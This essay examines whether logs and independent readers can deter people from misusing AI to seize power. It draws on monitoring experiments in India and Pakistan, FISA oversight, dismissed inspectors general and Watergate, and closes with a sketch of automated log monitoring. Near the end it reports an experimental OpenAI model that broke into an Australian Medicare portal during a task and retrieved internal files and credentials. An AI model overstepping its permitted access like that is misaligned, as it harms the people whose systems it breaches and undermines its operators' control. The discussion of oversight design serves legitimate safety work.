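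The rule would restrain a chief executive better if the explanation had to satisfy someone who didn't work for them, and if the pause took effect without anyone's approval. OpenAI is developing a similar system that would shut down a test if the people it pages fail to respond. With an automatic pause, no analyst would have to defy the chief executive, though someone would have to decide to switch access back on. But the chief executive could still order the engineers to remove the pause, and from their point of view the best time to do so would be long before it could stop them.

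Overruling a warning leaves witnesses. When OpenAI's managers decided not to call the police, about a dozen people knew what the messages said and that some of their colleagues had been worried. The Wall Street Journal reported the debate within two weeks of the killings. Berulis went to Congress only after his agency's official report was dropped. A usurper who silences one concern therefore risks leaving several people who might speak about it. That risk is greatest if they speak early, but the public accounts of Tumbler Ridge give no sign that any of the dozen called the police on their own in the eight months before the shooting.

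## Do records change behaviour when someone enforces them?

A single case like Teixeira's can't show what he would have done if his supervisors had enforced the rules. Field experiments can answer that kind of question, at least for less serious misconduct. Economists have run several in which some workers' conduct was recorded and others' was not, or in which similar records went to people with different reasons to act on them. Most involved salaried nurses, doctors and teachers in India and Pakistan who were often absent from work.

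### Two records in one district

In 2002 and 2003 researchers regularly visited government health posts in Udaipur district, Rajasthan, and found them closed 56 percent of the time, mostly because the nurse had not come to work. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) describes an attempt by the district government and a local charity, Seva Mandir, to change this. Seva Mandir fixed a register to the wall of each monitored post and supplied a locked, password-protected machine that stamped the date and time. The nurse had to sign and stamp the register three times on each monitored day. If she missed more than half of those days in a month, she would lose pay for every absence, and after a second such month she would be suspended.

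The researchers ran two trials. In the first, they randomly chose 33 posts with one nurse for monitoring on Mondays and left 39 as they were. In the second, at posts with two nurses, Seva Mandir monitored the newer nurse three days a week at 16 posts, with 12 others for comparison. Staff made unannounced visits to see who was there, so the results don't depend on the stamps. The researchers found the following Monday attendance at the single-nurse posts.

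| Period | Nurses with a stamping machine | Nurses without one |
|---|---|---|
| May to October 2006 | 59% | 30% |
| November 2006 to June 2007 | 43% | 43% |
| July 2007 | about 25% | about 35% |

The estimate of the early gain is imprecise because it is based on 146 visits, and its margin of error just reaches zero. The larger sample of visits on all days of the week also suggests a large gain, of about 24 percentage points. The newer nurses at the two-nurse posts kept their advantage for longer, but it too had disappeared by the end, about sixteen months after the scheme began.

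The registers suggest why. As attendance fell, recorded absences did not rise, but the nurses claimed more "exempt days", on which official duties took them elsewhere, and reported more broken machines. Some machines looked as if somebody had thrown them at a wall. Only the health officials above the nurses could check whether an exemption was genuine, and they refused to show the researchers their list. Official meetings had not increased, but the nurses were claiming more surveys and immunisation rounds, which nobody could verify. Officials docked pay in the early months but later punished hardly anyone.

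Banerjee and colleagues think the health officials never wanted the penalties. The head of the district proposed them and the officials probably couldn't refuse, but the officials received the nurses' complaints. Asking to cancel a scheme that only required nurses to turn up half the time would have been embarrassing, while granting exemptions was easy. Since everyone had followed the rules on paper, the head of the district had no grounds to discipline anybody. Throughout, Seva Mandir sent the district's chief health officer graphs of the rise in exempt days, so a lack of information doesn't explain the scheme's failure.

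The researchers assigned the machines at random, but the officials chose when to stop enforcing, so the link between exemptions and the fall in attendance is inferred from timing. Exemptions also can't fully explain why the gap on Mondays narrowed, because nearly half of the narrowing came from unmonitored nurses turning up more often, which lax enforcement elsewhere would not cause.

Seva Mandir had already had more success in its own village schools. In the experiment reported in *Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2012), a pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the beginning and end of each day. A day counted only if the photographs were at least five hours apart and showed enough children, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Encouraging Teacher Attendance through Monitoring with Cameras in Rural India*. Seva Mandir enforced this strictly and paid teachers between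 500 and 1,300 rupees a month, depending on the number of valid days. Teacher absence was 21 percentage points lower than in schools without cameras, and pupils' test scores rose by a modest 0.17 standard deviations. Banerjee and colleagues say that absence halved and that the scheme was much more sustained than the one for nurses.

In the schools, the photographs determined the pay, and the organisation that calculated it wanted the teachers to be there. Nobody in between had both the power to excuse an absence and a reason to do so. *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India*, a summary by the research network J-PAL, concludes that incentives quickly collapse if supervisors have "any discretion" over applying them. That is too strong a conclusion to draw from one scheme. Nurses do have real meetings to attend, and somebody has to excuse those absences. The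 officials in Udaipur also had to deal with the consequences of saying no, and nobody could overrule them when they said yes. The two experiments differ in more than discretion, since Seva Mandir's teachers were its own employees and had none of the protections of government staff.

An AI company also needs to exempt some work from logging, such as confidential legal work. If Varga, the head of security, approves the exemptions and Maddox's superiors set Varga's salary, he is in much the same position as the officials in Udaipur. The log could look orderly while a growing share of senior staff's activity was recorded as exempt or not recorded at all.

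### Recording without punishing

*The devil is in the details* (Dhaliwal and Hanna, 2017) studies a fingerprint scheme that the health department of Karnataka, a richer Indian state, designed and funded. The scheme ran in 140 rural health centres chosen at random from 322. Staff scanned a thumb on arriving and leaving, and a mobile phone sent the data to the state capital. The department planned to deduct unexplained absences from staff's leave, some of which they could otherwise turn into cash. The scheme was much larger than the camera programme, which covered about 60 one-teacher schools.

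The deductions hardly ever happened. A supervisor first had to send a written notice and wait for an explanation. Taking away the more valuable kind of leave also required a second notice, another reply, approval from a director outside the department running the scheme, and action by the state's accounts office. Supervisors made no real effort to do this, and they approved almost every request for an exemption. At one of the first training sessions, an official from headquarters told staff that she was reluctant to dock their leave. When the state urged supervisors by video conference to be stricter, attendance didn't change.

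Attendance still improved a little. In unannounced checks over more than a year, medical staff were present 37 percent of the time at other centres and 5.5 percentage points more at the monitored ones. Nurses, laboratory technicians and pharmacists accounted for the gain, and their attendance rose by about 7 points. Much of the improvement came in the mornings, and nurses said they had started taking earlier buses. Dhaliwal and Hanna suggest that these staff disliked looking delinquent to their superiors, even though their pay was safe. The effect was fairly steady for ten months, then seemed to shrink as the official who had introduced the scheme moved on and later officials lost interest.

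Doctors, who ran the centres, showed no detectable change from their usual attendance of about 31 percent. A fifth of the centres already had a vacant doctor's post, and the state feared losing more doctors to private practice. It allowed doctors five exempt days a month and staff nurses two, and doctors could approve their own exemptions. Supervisors told the researchers they expected doctors to attend on about 16 days a month and nurses on 23 or 24. Senior officials decided not to extend the scheme because nobody at any level was willing to enforce the penalties.

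Monitoring may also have moved some misconduct to places where nobody was recording it. Women who gave birth in the areas served by the monitored centres paid more for their deliveries, and knew less about the state benefits they were due, than women elsewhere. Dhaliwal and Hanna think some staff made up for their lost free time by overcharging patients and keeping benefits meant for them, though they could not observe this directly. For AI logs, the equivalent would be an executive who follows the rules on the logged system and misuses an unlogged copy of the model.

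A much larger effect comes from an American hospital, where staff sometimes look up the medical records of relatives, colleagues or acquaintances. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access*, followed 444 employees whom the hospital's monitoring system had flagged for this in the first seven months of 2018. On the night they were flagged, 219 of them received an email saying that they had opened a patient's record without any known work-related purpose, and that doing so without authorisation violated the patient's privacy. The other 225 received no email. Four of the employees who got the email (2 percent) did it again, compared with 90 of those who didn't (40 percent).

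The hospital punished nobody during the trial, so the email alone made the difference. But the hospital disciplined all of the offenders afterwards, and they may well have expected that. The trial therefore measured the effect of a believable threat over a few months. It can't show whether the emails would have kept working if staff had gradually learned that no punishment followed, as the nurses in Udaipur did.

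The write-up is careless in places. The trial is labelled nonrandomised, but the employees who got the email are described as randomly selected, and the statistical section describes an unrelated comparison of Medicaid costs that probably belongs to another paper. Culbertson also worked for Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patient records. A gap between 2 and 40 percent is hard to explain by carelessness, though the true effect could be smaller. The result is also narrow. Of the 326 repeat violations by people who got no email, 313 involved the same patient as the first, so the email mostly stopped people from going back to a record they were already curious about.

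*Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy*, a survey of 303 staff at a Taiwanese medical centre, found that both the certainty and the severity of punishment predicted whether people intended to comply. This fits the hospital result but adds little to it, because stated intentions to obey a privacy policy are weak evidence of what people will do.

### Changing who acts on the record

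Government inspectors in Punjab, Pakistan, are supposed to visit every rural clinic once a month. *Data and Policy Decisions* (Callen, Gulzar and colleagues, 2020) reports that fewer than a quarter of clinics had received the required visit when the study began. Inspectors in 18 randomly chosen districts, out of 35, received a phone app that logged the time and place of each visit and required a photograph of the inspector with the staff present. The reports went straight to an online dashboard for senior health officials.

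The researchers themselves checked a sample of 850 clinics. After six months, 52 percent of clinics in the app districts had been inspected in the previous month, against 26 percent elsewhere. After a year the figures were 34 and 24 percent, a gap that could be due to chance. The app produced better records and, for a while, more inspections, but staff attendance did not clearly improve at either point.

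The researchers had also built a small test into the dashboard. If an inspector found three or more of a clinic's seven staff missing, the clinic's row turned red. Nobody outside the research team knew the exact rule. Between 11 and 25 days later, doctors were present at 41 percent of the clinics that had turned red with exactly three staff missing, and at 24 percent of those that had not turned red because only two were missing. Senior officials could see the attendance figures for both sets of clinics, so the colour only drew their attention to information they already had. Government staff thought that the officials had then told the doctors off.

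This comparison is weaker than the rest of the experiment. It uses only 130 reports, and the researchers did not assign the red rows at random, so clinics with three absences might differ from clinics with two in other ways. Their checks for this supported the result, but the effect is no longer statistically clear when they include clinics further from the threshold. The effect was larger when the official receiving the data scored better on tests of personality and public spirit, and smaller where local politicians faced little competition. The researchers call these last findings speculative.

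If a red row really can nearly double doctors' attendance, the rule for which rows turn red matters as much as the record. Nobody in Punjab could game the rule, because nobody there knew it. At Maddox's company, Varga's team would probably write the rule, and Varga could tell Maddox what it was.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that changed the incentives of the people who made the record. The Indian state of Gujarat required certain industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors commonly reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians repeated a sample of the measurements,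 and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate reports. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

The plants must have cleaned up because they cared what the regulator would do with an honest report. The researchers changed several things together, so the result can't show whether random assignment, the central pool or the repeat measurements mattered most. But it does show that the same kind of audit, under the same law, can be nearly worthless or quite useful depending on whom the auditor has to please.

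### From absent nurses to a usurper

The main lesson of these experiments is that a record changes behaviour when the person who can impose a consequence wants to do so. Where that person preferred to avoid conflict, the gains were small or soon disappeared, even though the machines and rules stayed in place. The enforcers also had better excuses than they might have in a conspiracy. Health officials in Karnataka thought a doctor who came half the time was acceptable and hard to replace. Few people would take that view of a coup, so someone who recognised one in the logs might be much more willing to act. But preparations for a coup may look like an overdue repair, which a log reader could approve as easily as a health official approves an immunisation round.

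The results apply better to the people who handle a log than to the usurper. An analyst who is supposed to review prompts every week is much like an inspector who is supposed to visit a clinic every month, because both are subordinates with a dull, repeated duty that is easy to skip. A company could log the reviews themselves, so that someone outside the security team can check whether they happened. In Punjab, a similar measure doubled the number of inspections within six months but had lost most of its effect by the end of the year. Analysts might have to review a log for ten years without any usurper appearing. None of these experiments ran for nearly that long, and the analysts would have even less to keep them interested than an inspector who finds absent staff every month.

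Deterring someone who would seize power is a different problem, because the nurses and hospital staff could learn from experience. The nurses could tell from their pay whether anyone was enforcing the rule, and changed their behaviour accordingly. All 444 hospital employees had already opened a record improperly, even though their workplace prohibited this and monitored for it, and the email stopped them from doing it again. Someone seizing power needs to succeed only once, so a warning after the first offence would come too late.

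But preparations take repeated requests, and a warning could follow one of them. Suppose Maddox received a message the same night saying that her question about approvals had no known work purpose and that an outside reader had a copy. If she is an opportunist who has barely admitted to herself what she is considering, the message could well be enough to stop her. If she is committed, she may only become more careful, as Teixeira did after his unit's warnings. The hospital trial can't show which reaction is more likely, because it measured only repeat offences that the same system could detect.

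The penalty also works differently for a usurper. A nurse who stays at home on a Monday loses the money if officials enforce the rule, however pleasant her day was. A usurper is punished only if the attempt fails, so with a 90 percent chance of success, even the harshest punishment carries only a tenth of its weight in the decision. The gambler in the earlier example had even odds. To deter him at 90 percent by punishment alone, the state would have to make failure more than nine times as bad, which is impossible if he already expects to spend his life in prison. The log would have to lower his chance of success, and none of the six experiments measured anything like that. They measured how often people broke a rule, averaged over hundreds of people. Even while the penalties in Udaipur were working, the monitored nurses were absent from four in ten of the Monday checks. That was a good result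 for a health service, but a safeguard that has to stop a single determined person would need to fail far less often.

None of the experiments tested enforcement against the person at the top of an organisation. The doctors come closest, since they ran their own clinics in both Karnataka and Punjab. In Karnataka, where doctors approved their own exempt days and their superiors were anxious not to lose them, the fingerprint reader made no visible difference. In Punjab, doctors seem to have responded when a senior official outside the clinic saw a row marked red and complained. A doctor always has such an official above them, who only needs a reason to look. A chief executive has a board, at least on paper, but a head of government may have only the courts and the legislature, which a coup would probably begin by disabling.

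## What keeps a reader independent of the person being watched?

The doctors in Punjab seem to have come to work when somebody above their clinic complained. But a chief executive or a head of government can often choose, promote and dismiss everyone in a position to complain. A reader is independent if the person being watched cannot dismiss, instruct or pay them, or cut off their access to the log.

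A usurper who controls any of those things can sideline a reader without taking the risk of asking them to keep quiet. For example, the usurper could order a reorganisation and give efficiency as the only reason.

| What the watched person controls | What they can do without asking the reader for anything |
|---|---|
| Appointment | Choose someone loyal or incurious, or leave the post empty |
| Dismissal | Remove or transfer the reader before a suspicion becomes a finding |
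| Pay and budget | Freeze hiring or let a contract lapse until nobody has time to read |
| Access to the log | Supply late or incomplete extracts, or exempt some activity from recording |
| Legal protection | Threaten to sue or prosecute a reader who tells outsiders |
| Where reports go | Make sure every report reaches someone who will drop it |

The last two matter only once the reader has found something. The first four can work years before there is anything to find, and one of them may be enough. The Gujarat auditors reported more truthfully after researchers changed who chose and paid them.

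### Bribes and guardians

Economists have studied readers who are bribed more closely than readers who are sacked. Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) models an organisation with three levels: a principal who owns it, an agent who does the work, and a supervisor who sometimes sees evidence about the agent that the principal can't. The supervisor can hide this evidence but can't forge it, much like the reader of a tamper-evident log, so the agent may pay the supervisor to keep quiet.

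Tirole proved that the principal loses nothing by considering only contracts that give the supervisor and the agent no reason to collude. These contracts are expensive because the supervisor's reward for reporting must be at least as large as what the agent would pay for silence. The principal can save money by reducing what the agent stands to gain from that silence.

If Maddox were padding her expenses by £10,000 a year, her company could easily pay an analyst more to report her than she could pay for silence. If she were helping somebody take over a country, she could offer the analyst a ministry, which no company could match. But the analyst would get the ministry only if the plot succeeded, and no court would enforce the promise, whereas Tirole assumes that the supervisor and the agent keep their bargain.

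The model also assumes that the person at the top wants to know the truth. When the person being watched is the chief executive, the principal has to be the shareholders or the public, but the chief executive usually sets the supervisor's pay on their behalf.

Leonid Hurwicz discussed who should watch the supervisors in his 2007 Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* The title comes from the Roman poet Juvenal, who joked that a wife under guard would begin her affairs with the guards. If every guard needs another guard, the chain never ends. Hurwicz suggested that it can end if people at some level enforce the rules out of their own ethical standards, even against their own interests. The guards at each level below them then behave for fear of being caught by the level above.

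This is possible in principle, but Hurwicz did not prove that it happens in real institutions or show how common such people are. A usurper who appoints the guards at every level can also screen out principled people. So the chain needs at least one principled guard whom the usurper didn't choose.

### The State Department's own alarm

In June 2023 analysts at the US State Department caught a theft that Microsoft, which ran the department's email, had missed. Hackers linked to the Chinese government had obtained a secret key that Microsoft's systems use to verify users' identities. A separate flaw let them use it to open essentially any mailbox on Microsoft's business email service. They got into the mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the American ambassador to China.

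The department had prepared in two ways, according to the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts. It had paid for a premium licence that included a log of mailbox access, and its analysts had written their own rule, known as "Big Yellow Taxi", which raised an alert when software opened mail in an unusual way. The rule had produced false alarms before, and this activity could also have been normal, but the analysts investigated and contacted Microsoft on the day of the alerts. Microsoft's engineers took another ten days to discover that somebody was using a stolen key.

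Few, if any, of the other victims had bought the log. The board heard that few organisations analysed it in detail, so paying for it would not have been enough. The Commerce Department learned of its losses from Microsoft a week after the State Department's discovery. It couldn't check Microsoft's account, because Microsoft had not collected the detailed log for customers without the premium licence. Microsoft first dated the theft at Commerce to June 21, but audit logs it later supplied showed that the hackers were there by June 6.

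Microsoft didn't employ the State Department's analysts or help write their rule, but it did supply the log they relied on. That dependence did no harm here because Microsoft was a victim of the hackers, not their accomplice. Still, Microsoft was embarrassed, and it left an inaccurate explanation of the theft on its website for six months. A supplier that wanted to hide its own misuse could have left entries out of the log or declined to sell it. The case is good evidence that a second reader with a different rule is useful, but weak evidence about logs controlled by the suspect.

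### The people who audit FBI searches

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without an individual warrant. The collection includes messages from Americans who write to those foreigners, and FBI staff can search it for an American's name. Lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division, who don't work for the FBI, review the records of those searches and report violations to the surveillance court, whose judges review the programme every year. The FBI's own Office of Internal Auditing, created in 2020, also reviews the records.

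The outside readers exposed the problem. From about 2016 the division's lawyers found growing numbers of improper searches, and in 2018 the court held that the FBI's practices violated the Constitution. Over the next five years the FBI introduced new approvals, training and penalties, and Congress added more in 2024. The FBI ran about 57,000 searches for Americans in the year ending November 2023 and about 5,500 in the following year, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025). The inspector general concluded that widespread improper searching had apparently ended, and that oversight had brought the past problems to light.

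In May 2025 The Independent and Gizmodo's *FBI Director Kash Patel Abruptly Closes Internal Watchdog Office Overseeing Surveillance Compliance* repeated a New York Times report that Patel had closed the FBI's internal audit office. That October the DOJ Office of the Inspector General described a less drastic change. In March the FBI had told the auditors that they would join its Inspection Division and that their office would lose its assistant director's post. The head of the office resigned in April and was replaced by an acting section chief. The auditors were still reviewing every search labelled as about an American, and the reorganisation still needed the Justice Department's approval. A government fact sheet from March 2026 also credits the office with reviewing all such searches, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless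 Surveillance*.

The FBI demoted the office rather than abolishing it. But the unit that audits these searches had only three employees and three contractors, with more than a dozen posts vacant. Its leaders had candidates in background checks when the administration froze civilian hiring, and the contract that supplied half the staff was due to end in 2026. Each of these steps could have an innocent reason, but together they could leave fewer people to read the log.

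The FBI director can't reorganise the National Security Division, but his agency controls which search records the division sees. The division's lawyers have no access to the FBI's systems and rely on search logs that the FBI sends them every week. Around August 2024 they learned of a filter that let FBI staff narrow their results to particular people, some of them probably Americans. The lawyers concluded that each use of the filter was a search, but the system had never recorded these searches, so nobody can now check the old ones. The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025 and restored it after changing the system to record its use.

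The internal auditors had been reading the same incomplete logs. The inspector general had relied on the division's findings without examining searches independently. Anyone who could decide what the system recorded could therefore affect what all three sets of readers found.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a post on a law blog, summarises a more favourable review by staff of the federal privacy board. The review found that the FBI's compliance rate for searches about Americans was 98.5 percent, up from the 82 percent that internal auditors found in a sample from 2020 and 2021. But the rate can only cover searches that the FBI's systems recorded as searches.

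The dispute over filters continued in March 2026, when the surveillance court objected to filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the required approvals and records, according to press reports summarised by IBTimes UK. The court still allowed another year of collection. The ruling is secret. Officials had until September 13 to publish it or a summary, and by late October they had done neither. On November 24, EPIC, a privacy group, sued for its release. The president can't dismiss the judges, but they depend on his officials to make their findings public.

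Section 702 lapsed in June, and the agencies now collect under a court order that runs until March 2027. According to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, a bill that the House passed in April would have the Office of the Director of National Intelligence review all FBI searches for Americans each month. The Senate voted 47 to 52 against taking it up. The FBI director couldn't dismiss these reviewers, but the president could still dismiss the Director of National Intelligence, whom they work for.

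The records are also least complete for the most sensitive searches. The FBI's deputy director must personally approve most searches about politicians and journalists. The inspector general asked the FBI to record every such request, including those the deputy director turns down. The FBI refused, saying this would take additional resources, and the inspector general replied that a spreadsheet would be enough.

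### Seventeen inspectors general

Congress created inspectors general in 1978, after Watergate, as independent watchdogs inside federal agencies. To make them harder to remove, it requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and a substantive reason before dismissing one. On January 24, 2025, the White House dismissed seventeen of them in identical two-sentence emails that cited "changing priorities", according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general*. The dismissals covered all but two of the cabinet agencies that have an inspector general. In the same week, the Department of Homeland Security ended the terms of everyone on its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board.

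Eight of the inspectors general sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found that President Trump had broken the law, and Spector quotes her as adding, "That much is obvious." But she declined to reinstate them while the case went on. Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) reports that she did not consider losing 30 days of work irreparable harm, and The Washington Times (2025) reports that she said Trump could dismiss them again.

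On that reasoning, the law gives an inspector general about a month. That could be long enough for someone who reads logs to finish a report or brief a committee of Congress, which a reader who loses access on the day the dismissal email arrives can't do. The dismissals don't show that the White House wanted to hide anything, and the staff of each office stayed. But the president nominates the successors, so a president who worried about a log could have chosen who read it next.

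Whether a reader is independent depends on whom they are watching. The readers of the FBI's search logs illustrate this.

| Reader | Can an FBI agent remove them? | Can the FBI director? | Can the president? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The FBI's internal auditors | No | Yes | Yes |
| The National Security Division | No | No | Yes |
| The Justice Department's inspector general | No | No | Yes, lawfully after 30 days' notice |
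| The surveillance court's judges | No | No | No |

All four would be independent readers of a log about a junior agent, if the log was complete. Only the judges would be independent if the log were about the president, and most of what they know comes from the Justice Department.

### Nixon's tapes

President Richard Nixon recorded his own conversations, then ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor who wanted the tapes. In February 1971 he had the Secret Service install hidden recorders in the White House. Only a few aides and technicians knew about them until July 1973, when Alexander Butterfield, a former aide, told Senate investigators. Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor looking into the Watergate burglary and its cover-up, subpoenaed recordings of nine conversations. Judge John Sirica ordered Nixon to hand over the tapes, and an appeals court largely upheld the order on October 12.

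Nixon offered summaries instead, which a friendly senator would check against the tapes, and told Cox to ask for nothing more. Cox refused. On October 20 Nixon ordered the attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss Cox. Richardson refused and resigned, because he had promised the Senate that he would protect Cox's independence. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and lost his job. The third-ranking official, Robert Bork, then carried out the order because he believed the president had the right to give it.

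Nixon needed only one of the three officials to agree to the dismissal. If each had a one in three chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would agree was about 70 percent. If the dismissal had required all three signatures, the chance would have been about 4 percent. An official's refusal on principle does little to protect a reader if the person giving the order can keep asking others until one agrees.

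Dismissing Cox didn't stop the case, because the subpoena came from a grand jury and Sirica's order to comply with it was still in force. Nixon couldn't dismiss the judge or the jurors. Cox's staff kept working, members of Congress introduced resolutions to impeach the president, and three days later Nixon's lawyer told Sirica that he would hand over the tapes. In November another federal judge ruled that the dismissal had been illegal, but as with the inspectors general in 2025, the ruling did not return Cox to his job.

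The next special prosecutor, Leon Jaworski, was better protected because his terms barred Nixon from dismissing him without the agreement of eight congressional leaders from both parties. Jaworski subpoenaed 64 more conversations, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the subpoena in July 1974. On one of those tapes, Nixon approved a plan to have the CIA obstruct the FBI's investigation. He resigned days after its release.

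The Secret Service, which kept the tapes, was a much weaker barrier than the courts. After Butterfield's disclosure it handed the tapes to a White House aide, so Nixon could have had them destroyed by asking one person, or burned them himself. Some of his advisers urged him to destroy them before the subpoena arrived. In his memoirs he wrote that he had seen the tapes as insurance in case others turned on him. One tape, from three days after the burglary, has a gap of eighteen and a half minutes. Experts whom Sirica appointed concluded that somebody had erased that section in at least five separate operations, and nobody has established who. The courts got the rest of the record because Nixon had no power over the judges and because he misjudged whom the tapes would help.

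### When the reader is the danger

A reader with full access to an AI company's logs would learn about its lawsuits, its acquisition plans and its employees' illnesses. A reader chosen by an opposition party could learn how a government planned to win its next vote. The FBI's improper searches show that people with legitimate access to private messages misuse that access, in that case often because they misunderstood the rules. The reader's job would also appeal to someone trying to seize power, since the logs reveal what rivals are planning.

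A second problem is that only people with security clearances may read logs of military or intelligence work. The executive branch grants clearances and can withdraw them, so the reader again depends on the people being watched.

One reply is to give readers only part of the log. They could see the account, time and kind of request for every entry, but open the text only after writing down a reason. FBI staff must now justify in writing any search for an American and get approval first, and improper searches have fallen sharply. But several witnesses told the inspector general that some colleagues had also stopped making proper searches, for fear of what they called "FISA jail". A log reader with the same fear would leave Maddox's entries closed. Partial access also fails if the company chooses which part the reader sees, as with Forethought's redacted reports. The reader has to choose, and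 can check the entries against the log's published hashes to confirm that the company hasn't altered them.

Another way to keep readers independent is to use several from rival institutions, who would have reasons to expose one another's abuses. The protection depends on how many must agree to open an entry. If any *k* of *n* readers can open it together, a spy needs *k* corrupt readers, and a usurper who wants the entry to stay closed needs to recruit *n* − *k* + 1. Cryptographers can enforce this rule by splitting the decryption key into shares.

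| Readers | Needed to open an entry | Corrupt readers a spy needs | Recruits a usurper needs to keep it closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 9 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The last two columns always add up to *n* + 1. With a fixed number of readers, if a spy needs one more person, the usurper has to recruit one fewer. Adding readers improves both figures only if the readers answer to different people. If one official can replace three of the five readers, that official may not have to recruit anyone.

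Courts can also decide who reads which records. The appeals court in Nixon's case had Sirica listen to the tapes in private and pass on only what the grand jury needed, so the prosecutor never got unrestricted access to the president's conversations. This deals well with the privacy objection, but somebody must first have a reason to ask a court for the records. Cox had the testimony of John Dean, Nixon's former lawyer, who had taken part in the cover-up. A judge would probably not open a chief executive's prompts because of one question about who approves changes to training code.

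Courts can also be slow. More than a year passed between Cox's subpoena and the release of the tape that ended Nixon's presidency. In emergencies, American surveillance law lets the attorney general order surveillance at once but requires an application to the court within seven days. A log reader could work under a similar rule, opening an entry immediately and justifying it to a judge within the week. A reader who opened entries out of curiosity or malice would then have to explain each one to a judge they didn't choose.

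## Can software read the logs in time?

A reader who has a week to justify opening an entry can stop only a seizure of power that takes longer than that. Four things have to happen before the usurper's position becomes irreversible, and the time they take adds up:

recording + noticing + deciding + responding < time left before the seizure is irreversible

The time left to respond depends on which request the reader catches. If Maddox needs six months to prepare, catching her first request leaves six months, but catching only her last may leave a few hours.

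Once plotters act openly, the outcome is usually decided quickly. In January 2001 dissident soldiers in Ivory Coast attacked state broadcasters and the president's residence at night and announced a takeover. Loyal troops had defeated them by the end of the next day. The Turkish coup attempt of July 2016 began in the evening and had largely failed by morning. This speed fits Singh's view that soldiers side with whoever they expect to win, because a small early lead can then decide the outcome.

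Researchers who count coups often treat an attempt as successful once the plotters have held power for more than seven days. The median intrusion in Mandiant's latest figures went unnoticed for 14 days, and Anthropic's transcripts went unread for about three months. With delays that long, people reading the logs could catch a plot only while the usurper was still preparing it. Software could notice much faster, but a case from 2026 shows that much of the delay can come from other causes.

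### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that lacked the full safeguards of its public products and that it did not intend to release. One task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which reproduces much of the company's statement. The model should have used published statistics. Instead, it tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It ran commands on the portal, wrote files and retrieved internal ones. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records.

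This happened on June 18 in the United States and early on June 19 in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

| Stage | Dates in Australia | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI notices the break-in in its own records | June 19 to August 12 | up to 54 |
| OpenAI tells the Australian government | August 12 to September 10 | at least 29 |
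| The news reaches the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator | September 10 to 19 | 9 |

OpenAI found the break-in only because the attack on Hugging Face had prompted it to review billions of past training and evaluation runs. It then emailed a public tip-off address at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff opened the message almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and a weekend passed before they began to test whether the reported flaw was real.

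Even if software had noticed the break-in immediately, the warning would still have taken 38 days to reach the prime minister's office if the people involved had behaved the same way. Services Australia could also have noticed the break-in itself. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay and wanted investigators to find out why government systems had missed the breach.

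OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the apology to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. He said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Partial information can mislead, though. OpenAI wrote in its September 10 email that it had found no evidence of the model accessing credentials, but eighteen days later it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. A recipient who relied on the email might have left their passwords unchanged, but they would also have done so if they had heard nothing.

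A legal deadline could shorten the middle stage. The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days and the most severe within two days, according to Fortune (2026). In November, Australia's government accepted a recommendation to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). These deadlines usually run from the day the company becomes aware of the incident, so they never begin for a company that never reads its logs. A reporting law therefore also needs to require companies to check their logs, or it will reward those that check least.

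### How automated review works

Software can shorten the noticing stage from weeks to minutes. A system that watches how people use an AI model might work like this:

1. It groups log entries into sessions, each covering one continuous piece of work.
2. It scores each session for signs of misuse. A simple rule might add points when somebody asks who approves changes to a military model. Alternatively, a second AI model reads the prompts, outputs and tool calls, and estimates how suspicious they are.
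3. It links sessions by the same user, and compares them with that person's role. A question about hiding behaviour from auditors means one thing from a safety researcher and another from an aide in the chief executive's office.
4. It compares the combined score with a threshold. Above the threshold, it sends an alert to a person, or blocks the session until somebody approves it.

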